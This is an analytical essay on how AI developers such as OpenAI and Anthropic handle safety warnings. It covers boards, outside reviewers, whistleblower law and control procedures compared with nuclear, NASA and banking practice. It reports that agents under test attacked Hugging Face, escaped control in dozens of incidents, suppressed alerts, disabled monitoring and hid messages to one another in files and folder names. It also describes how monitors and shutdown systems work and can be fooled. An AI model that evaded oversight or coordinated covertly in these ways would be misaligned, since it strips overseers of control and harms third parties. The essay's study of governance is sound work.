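The directors weakened their position by how they handled Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion, but had not conducted a full inquiry, notified important stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not a concern about product safety. Staff might react differently if a board explained that it was stopping a dangerous model, but they would still have to believe the board over a chief executive they knew much better.

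### What the boards can do now

OpenAI's directors have since gained a narrower power that should be easier to use. In October 2025 the company restructured its commercial side and agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Those terms make the Safety and Security Committee part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, may observe meetings of the commercial company's board but does not sit on it. The Foundation also appoints that board and can remove its members.

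Staff are much less likely to revolt over a delayed model than over a dismissed chief executive, so the committee can probably use its power to delay a release, but it has to know when to do so. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the people who want to launch a model also describe its risks. The attack on Hugging Face came from models under test that nobody had proposed to release, and a committee that hears mainly about launches could easily have missed those tests.

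Anthropic's Board can dismiss the chief executive, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to work through the directors it elects. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the Trust would elect a majority of the Board within four years. The same design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, so investors could weaken the Trust in a serious dispute.

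The Trust also has some power to get information for itself. Anthropic promises to brief it regularly on model training, capability tests and safeguards. The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewer. A trustee who doubts the chief executive's account can therefore get a second opinion, but the policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model while the reviewer works.

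### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a report after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved it. The company sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

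The outside reviewer sees nearly everything in the report, since Anthropic allows itself to remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer cannot publish trade secrets but can criticise the report, the redactions and the company's behaviour during the review. The reviewer sees much more than the public does, but Anthropic's own experts wrote the report.

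METR published two assessments of Anthropic in autumn 2026. The first, on 20 October, examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

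The next release decision depends heavily on why the risk is low. If safeguards keep it low, the company may be able to release a more capable model with the same safeguards. But the main reason for reassurance could disappear with the next model if the risk is low because of the current models' limits. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

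METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that confidential access is worth having, but readers cannot see those examples and so have to take part of METR's judgement on trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, drew on internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers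 speed up.

That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means the public sees METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's work without publishing the secrets.

In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. The filing came five days after METR's assessment, though the timing alone does not show that the assessment influenced Anthropic's decision. Meeting the threshold affects future reviews because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers models over that threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Before it met the threshold, the company had promised only to work towards regular reviews, unless the Trust asked for one.

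METR cannot stop a release or dismiss anyone. Its influence depends on whether the Board, staff, customers or regulators act on what it writes, and Anthropic largely decides what access it gets.

### Reporting a leader from inside

Employees can learn of a problem long before a director or a reviewer does. Anthropic lets them raise possible breaches of its policy, anonymously or under their own names, with the RSO or with an executive who does not report to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO also goes to at least one Board member.

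Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it confirms and document its findings. The Board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. The company promptly tells the Board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation, and it does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

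The Board safeguard covers the RSO but does not mention the chief executive, who shares the final decision on Risk Reports. The alternative recipient is an executive, who may well report to the chief executive. An employee who thinks the chief executive broke the policy therefore has no guaranteed route to a director. Anthropic could fix this by adding a few words to the policy.

Timing can also be a problem. The engineer in the invented example finds the edited log on a Thursday, and the launch is due on Tuesday. A Board member hears at once if she reports that the RSO ignored a rule, but if she accuses someone else, the Board may not hear until the next quarterly update unless the company confirms a serious risk sooner. The investigators would largely control how soon the company confirmed it.

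OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy gives staff several internal routes, including an anonymous hotline. It prohibits retaliation and preserves employees' right to go to government agencies. OpenAI's separate response plan for safety incidents lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company might detect a problem. It also sets out how to judge severity and which internal teams to notify. The public summary of the plan does not identify those teams, so an outsider cannot tell whether a report about a senior leader would reach anyone independent of that leader.

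### Three dismissals and the line between escalation and leaking

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

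OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it acted after "a thorough investigation". OpenAI has not published the findings.

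The three gave their side in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and another advisory council. In that letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI's Astra model. They answer the other accusations separately:

- Korbak says the company told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was part of his job, and the letter argues that OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an inquiry at the time.
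- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring. He says he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and had the support of senior people.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

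Huo quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also told her that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for sharing secrets, even if that person also raises awkward concerns. It has to protect security details and customers' data, and an outside safety group is not automatically entitled to everything an employee thinks it should see. But the three have given a fairly specific account, and OpenAI has answered in general terms. That could be because it is protecting confidential details or because its case is weak.

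The main disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", while they say the norms changed. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include setting out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That agreement suggests something was left to clarify, though the company might have accepted the advice even if its rules were already good.

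Forlini quotes a social media post in which Korbak said he learned in a meeting with the head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. If his account is right, the person responsible for much of the work under outside scrutiny also delivered the dismissal of the reviewers' main contact. That is a good reason for someone else to examine the dismissal, although it doesn't make the dismissal improper. Kolter's committee would be a natural choice, and could ask for the messages, the rules in force on each date and any approvals the three received. The public replies came from the company and the unnamed research leader, not from the committee.

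In the meantime, other staff have to guess what they are allowed to say. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made staff afraid to speak. This claim obviously serves their interests, but if it is true, OpenAI's researchers may tell METR less next time.

### Who the law protects, and for telling whom

California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a contractor or salesperson who sees the same evidence would not. California's general whistleblower law gives other employees some protection when they report suspected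 lawbreaking.

A covered employee may report either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
- a breach of SB 53 itself.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This section of the law would not protect someone merely for telling a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR.

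The protection is strong for people who meet these conditions. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy for complaints about the chief executive.

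The hypothetical engineer, who put the chance of a real problem at 3 per cent, would have trouble claiming the first kind of protection, because a doubt worth checking falls short of reasonable cause to believe that there is a substantial danger. The second kind might help her more, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. If such a framework said that any edited log must go to the head of safety, she could report a breach without having to show that the model was dangerous. A defined trigger can therefore protect the person who reports and make a report more likely.

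This check works only if the rule is in a document the company is legally bound to follow. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also addresses the law separately, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Breaching a voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law, but staff may not realise this when deciding whether to report a breach.

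Companies also have some influence over what counts as a breach, since they write the frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's department would not confirm or deny an investigation. A vague framework makes a breach harder to prove, which gives companies an incentive to write vague ones.

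New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, will take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. It adds no whistleblower protection, so New York staff will still rely mainly on the state's general employment law.

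The European Union goes further on who should hold which job. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

- oversight, for example by a board committee;
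- ownership, by executives such as the head of research;
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer;
- assurance, for example by internal audit.

Under the code's model arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Neither Anthropic's appointment of its chief science officer as RSO in 2024 nor OpenAI's combined post of vice-president of research and safety would have fitted this arrangement. A company could comply by giving the monitoring role to somebody else, or by showing that another arrangement works equally well. The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, without which the separation of roles would exist mostly on the organisation chart.

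EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go public. Someone at a developer's Dublin office may therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who has seen the same log.

### What California learned by demanding it

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

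California could demand information that OpenAI had not chosen to publish, and it served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

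If those figures count the same kind of incident, the public knew of at most about a third of them. The figures may count different things, because OpenAI could have grouped related events or left out minor ones in its public disclosures. The allegations are also untested in court. Still, no voluntary review of OpenAI is known to have produced a comparable figure.

The complaint and OpenAI's account differ on the important question of whether an outsider or OpenAI's own staff discovered the failure. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led its own responders to the agents, and that they contacted Hugging Face the next day. Evidence in court may settle the question.

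OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified, and he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His concern is fair, because Bonta uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October admission that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If honest reports mainly attract lawsuits, companies may publish fewer of them, so concealment should probably be punished more heavily than disclosure.

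The possible penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations. But a court order requiring OpenAI to alter its practices is the remedy most likely to change how the company works.

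The suit names the two organisations, not their executives. If California wins, the judge can require the company to change its testing, but the people who approved the July tests may keep their jobs unless a board also acts.

### When every check reads the same report

Adding more checks helps less if they all depend on the same information. Suppose that a company's risk report leaves out one serious problem in five, and that each outside reader spots 80 per cent of the problems it includes. With three independent readers, the chance that at least one of them spots a given problem is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 79 per cent. A fourth reader raises it only to about 80 per cent, because none of them can see what the report omits.

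A source that doesn't depend on the report helps much more. If employees reported half of the omitted problems directly to a director, the figure with three readers would rise to about 89 per cent. A regulator that demanded the underlying records could have a similar effect, though usually after a delay.

Anthropic's Board and Trust depend heavily on the people they check, but less than if they saw only a finished report, because they also receive the internal criticism. OpenAI's committee depends more on its executives' briefings, unless it uses its power to demand further information. METR can test a company's claims against internal data, but the company decides which data METR sees. California depends least on cooperation once it has a subpoena, but it can't ask the right questions until it knows that something is wrong.

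Only employees can notice an omission before a launch. At Anthropic, at least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, and any of them might know about a failed test that its drafters left out. A director who wants to hear about such omissions could meet some of these employees without the chief executive or the RSO present.

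## Procedures that reduce dependence on individuals

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI adopted or promised procedures meant to prevent another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all of them have older equivalents in nuclear power, spaceflight, firefighting or banking, so there is some evidence of how well they work and what drawbacks they have. No single procedure fixes all six steps in handling a warning: noticing a problem, judging it serious, reporting it, getting the report to someone with authority, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

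### OpenAI's reforms and its autumn pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first changes. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and held its largest planned training run for longer.

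The lasting changes came in stages:

- Monitoring software inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.
- If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
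- A new protocol will list the behaviours that require escalation and the teams that must respond. It will also settle who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.
- Before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release, it has to pass a review.

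The 30-minute rule was in force by 18 August, but the protocol was still a plan when OpenAI published its technical report later that month. Safety cases are less advanced. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

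From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the stricter arrangements that followed, under which the company trains frontier models without live internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

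The September pause is mixed evidence for the reforms. A model got online about a month after OpenAI had announced tighter network controls, so those controls were not good enough. But the company then stopped its most valuable work for eleven days, even though the model's access was limited. In June, its on-call staff had found something worse and let the run continue. Outsiders don't know who ordered the pause, or whether a written rule required it.

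### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

Two days after the pause ended, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its guardrails after it finds problems. He said this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

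His alternative is to copy nuclear power and aviation, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

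The items on OpenAI's list are real, and the company had just shelved a planned launch of Astra because the model failed its safety tests. But OpenAI said little in its reply about Robinson's main complaint, which was about pace. According to The News International, he thinks the problem is the company's culture, not a missing rule. His view is a challenge for anyone who hopes to fix oversight with procedures, particularly because he drafted the company's main one.

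The comparison with nuclear plants applies better to staffing than to technical design. Engineers can give a reactor three pumps when one would be enough because they know how pumps fail, and nobody knows nearly as well how the next AI model will fail. But a rule that someone qualified must always be on duty works regardless of what that person is monitoring.

Nuclear plants don't always live up to their reputation, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had inspections, written limits and a regulator on site, but the owner had persuaded the regulator to let the plant run some weeks past the proposed inspection date. These safeguards had not stopped people from explaining away the signs for years,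 which supports Robinson's point about culture.

### Triggers with a time limit

A defined trigger mainly fixes the second step, judging whether a problem is serious. Adding a time limit also helps with the fifth step, because it determines what happens if nobody decides.

Nuclear operators have for decades followed rules that limit how much depends on one person's judgement. At many American reactors, if one of the two emergency diesel generators fails, the operators have 72 hours to repair it. After that they must start shutting the reactor down, even if the plant's best engineer is certain that the other generator is fine. She would have to ask the regulator for more time.

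In AI, the idea goes back at least to 2023, when the UK government asked developers, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more useful than most earlier examples because the work stops unless somebody can justify carrying on. In June the responders only had to conclude that stopping was unnecessary. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because they had just confirmed it.

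The rule still leaves room for individual judgement. Teams are "expected" to pause, not required to, and somebody has to decide what counts as conclusive, probably a tired engineer who knows how much the run has already cost.

People also learn to meet a threshold without serving its purpose. English ambulance services once had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the limit. An AI team with a 30-minute deadline could similarly get into the habit of declaring alerts false at minute 28. A director could check for this by asking when in the half-hour teams make their decisions, and how many dismissed alerts turned out to be real.

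Rules also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. In May OpenAI's agents left one another notes in ordinary files. After the company rebuilt the server in July, other agents put their messages in folder names instead. A trigger that covered only message files would have missed these. OpenAI's planned list uses broader descriptions, such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. These should last longer than thresholds for what a model can do, because "an isolated model has reached the internet" means the same thing however capable the model is. But they need more interpretation, so they still depend on an expert's judgement.

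A stricter trigger produces more false alarms. These could cause many needless stops, and people who see too many of them can learn to ignore the rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show its real motives. An investigator that reads the reasoning may therefore dismiss an alert it should pass on.

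### One incident lead, with a deputy

Appointing a single incident lead fixes the fourth step, which is getting a report to someone with authority. In early summer, OpenAI's security and research staff each knew part of what was happening, but nobody was responsible for combining what they knew.

Firefighters solved a similar problem after the Californian wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies struggled to work together. Under the Incident Command System, the first qualified officer to arrive takes command, whatever their rank. When someone more senior or experienced takes over, the two hold a briefing and everyone learns who is now in charge. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a large Californian fire department and attributed its reliability partly to how easily people could take on, change and hand over roles.

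In this system, command belongs to a role that dozens of people are trained to fill. A company that appoints one brilliant incident manager and trains nobody else improves its routing but becomes dependent on that person. The main burden is therefore training several leads, most of whom will be doing other work on any given day.

In its plan, OpenAI promises clear ownership of safety, security and alignment concerns and more precise lists of who must respond. The plan does not name one position to lead every incident. Clarifying "decision rights", as OpenAI also promises, may have the same effect, but a list of teams can also lead to a crowded call in which each team assumes another will decide.

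Named deputies are cheaper and easier to arrange. They help most when the leader and deputy are rarely unreachable at the same time, so a company should choose a deputy whose schedule differs from the leader's. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. This covers cases where both people miss the page, but it will sometimes end a harmless test.

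A deputy needs the leader's powers as well as a way to contact her. Typical American reactor licences set a minimum crew for the control room and allow it to be one person short for at most two hours after an unexpected absence. No AI developer is known to have a comparable rule for the people who approve its models. Anthropic could adopt one by naming a deputy to its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and barring releases while both posts are empty.

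Preparing a deputy is demanding because she will not be ready to take over unless she sees the same evidence as the leader and makes some of the real decisions. Little research directly examines how well deputies work in safety roles. A deputy would help with illness and ordinary resignations, but much less if a rival hired the whole team.

### Who can stop the work

Stop authority, the recognised power to halt work without prior approval, removes the fourth step and speeds up the last two. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system should keep working when other systems fail, and it stops the models if it breaks down itself. This fixes a weakness seen in July, when the company needed days to find and shut down everything that used the models behind the attack.

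The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. If the alert takes its full 30 minutes and the teams take their full 30 minutes to assess it, a halt comes about 61 minutes after the monitoring first flags a concern. That is still much faster than the response on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. Control Room accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the 61 minutes, so any further improvement will have to come mostly from faster decisions.

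Responders who are paged can end the experiments concerned, so at least the staff on call have this authority. It is not public who else can order a halt, whether a research leader can overrule one, or whether an engineer who isn't on call could stop a colleague's run. These details matter more than the speed of the response. A responder who is formally allowed to stop a training run, but expects an angry call from the chief scientist for doing so, has less authority in practice.

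*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time spent with the crews of American aircraft carriers, where aircraft land on a crowded deck every minute or so. Even the most junior person on deck has the power, and the duty, to suspend flying on seeing a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish anyone for being wrong, and they often publicly praise people for being right. In terms of the invented engineer's calculation, the navy keeps the personal penalty for a false alarm close to zero and raises the benefit of a correct one.

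Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had formal authority to stop any job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010 the crew kept working despite several signs that oil and gas were entering the well, and the blowout killed 11 people. American investigators listed the failure to stop work as a contributing cause. Some of those present misread the signs, so they never considered using their authority. The job was also weeks behind schedule. Stop authority therefore depends on earlier steps, such as reading warning signs correctly, and on how managers treated the last person who used it.

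Companies also differ on when stopping is worthwhile. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were solid enough to make a pause unnecessary, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Creating a power to stop does not change who judges whether stopping is worthwhile.

### Columbia and the technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. As with Challenger 17 years earlier, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger, and they couldn't do this without the images.

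The accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". It also objected that shuttle managers who were responsible for cost and schedule could waive the technical requirements for their own programme. Of the 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, 3,233 were flying on waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

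The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This would take part of the fifth step, deciding, away from the people with the most to gain from going ahead.

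NASA's first version, in 2004 and 2005, gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual specialists holding "warrants" for particular technical areas. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the engineering departments and directors of its regional centres. The new system was simpler and used managers who already had standing, but it was less like the separate body the board had described. NASA still has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with a line of appeal that bypasses the project manager.

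The arrangement had an early test in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the danger was mainly to the vehicle and chose not to appeal. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

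The safe return does not show that Griffin was right. But this overruling had everything that OpenAI's lacked: two named experts put their dissent in writing, the decision-maker gave his reasons beforehand, and everybody knew whom to hold responsible. Putting dissent in writing takes very little effort. NASA later made it a formal process, in which an employee who still disagrees can require the next level of management to consider the dispute. Such a record mostly repairs the fifth step and makes reporting a bit easier, since objecting becomes a normal part of the procedure. A company's lawyers may be less comfortable with it, because a written warning can become evidence in court.

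After Columbia, the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is only weak evidence that NASA's changes made it safer, because it had lost just two crews in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a 67 per cent chance of 22 safe flights in a row even if NASA had changed nothing.

The American navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the Thresher, with 129 people on board. It then created SUBSAFE, a certification programme in which the project manager may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has judged acceptable. The navy has lost one submarine since, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This record suggests that SUBSAFE helped, though it cannot explain the whole improvement because submarines changed in many other ways over those decades.

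An AI developer would find it harder than NASA to staff a technical authority. NASA had thousands of engineers to draw on, while a company may have ten people who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, most of whom are building the next one. Moving three of them out of research would slow the work, and their knowledge might be out of date within a year. They would probably also own shares in the company, a conflict of interest that new reporting lines would not remove. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but the *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject the group's recommendations, so the SAG lacks the binding power over waivers that the Columbia board proposed for NASA's technical authority.

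### What banks learned about chief risk officers

Banks offer the best numbers on whether a risk expert's position makes a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score covered:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid;
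- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whom banks' risk officers report to. The sample had about 370 American banks, but data on the risk officer's position were available for far fewer. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board,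 were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with slightly worse results.

Both findings are correlations, and they may arise because cautious banks both choose strong risk officers and make safer loans. In an invented example, half of all banks are cautious and have a 10 per cent chance of heavy losses, while the rest have a 30 per cent chance. Strong risk officers work at 80 per cent of the cautious banks and 20 per cent of the others. Heavy losses would hit 14 per cent of the banks with strong officers and 26 per cent of those without, even though the officers had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by following the same banks over time, but a bank can become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year.

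By contrast, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. One of their explanations is that other managers became less careful about risk once monitoring it was someone else's job.

Taken together, the results suggest that appointing a risk officer may do little, or even some harm, but that an officer with high standing and access to the board may help. At an AI company, it would therefore be useful to know how the head of safety's pay compares with the head of research's, and whether she meets directors without the chief executive present. Neither is public at OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks also have decades of data on loans that went bad, so a bank's risk officer can support an objection with figures that her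 counterpart at an AI company doesn't have.

### Audits and drills

Internal auditors look for failures anywhere on the escalation path, usually after the event. They work for the company but report to a committee of the board, which protects them somewhat from the managers they examine. At OpenAI, an auditor could take fifty alerts from October, including some that staff had dismissed, and check who received each page, how long the decision took and whether anyone wrote down the reasons. A similar review at the time would have found the 27 June decision within weeks.

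In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that frontier developers should have internal auditors, but concedes that they would struggle to find people with the right skills. Evidence from other companies is encouraging but correlational. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with more competent and independent auditors. Auditors are better at checking whether staff followed a rule than at judging whether an expert read a log correctly.

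Drills test the steps that people rarely perform. OpenAI has begun using its strongest models to attack its own containment continually, and it plans to use decoys and automated probes to check that its alarms work. These are good tests of the technical systems, but they don't show whether a responder woken on a holiday weekend would know how to use Control Room or dare to use it. The company could test this by sending a realistic false alert at an inconvenient hour and timing the response, ideally after telling the head of safety not to answer her phone.

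Some of the best evidence for drills comes from maternity wards. Southmead Hospital in Bristol trained all its midwives and doctors to deal with shoulder dystocia, a rare emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott et al., 2008) compared births before and after the training. Among babies whose shoulders got stuck, the share who were injured fell from 9.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent. That is a large fall for a few hours of training a year, though other improvements at the hospital may have contributed to it, and midwives know exactly which emergency they are practising for.

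### The argument for deferring to expertise

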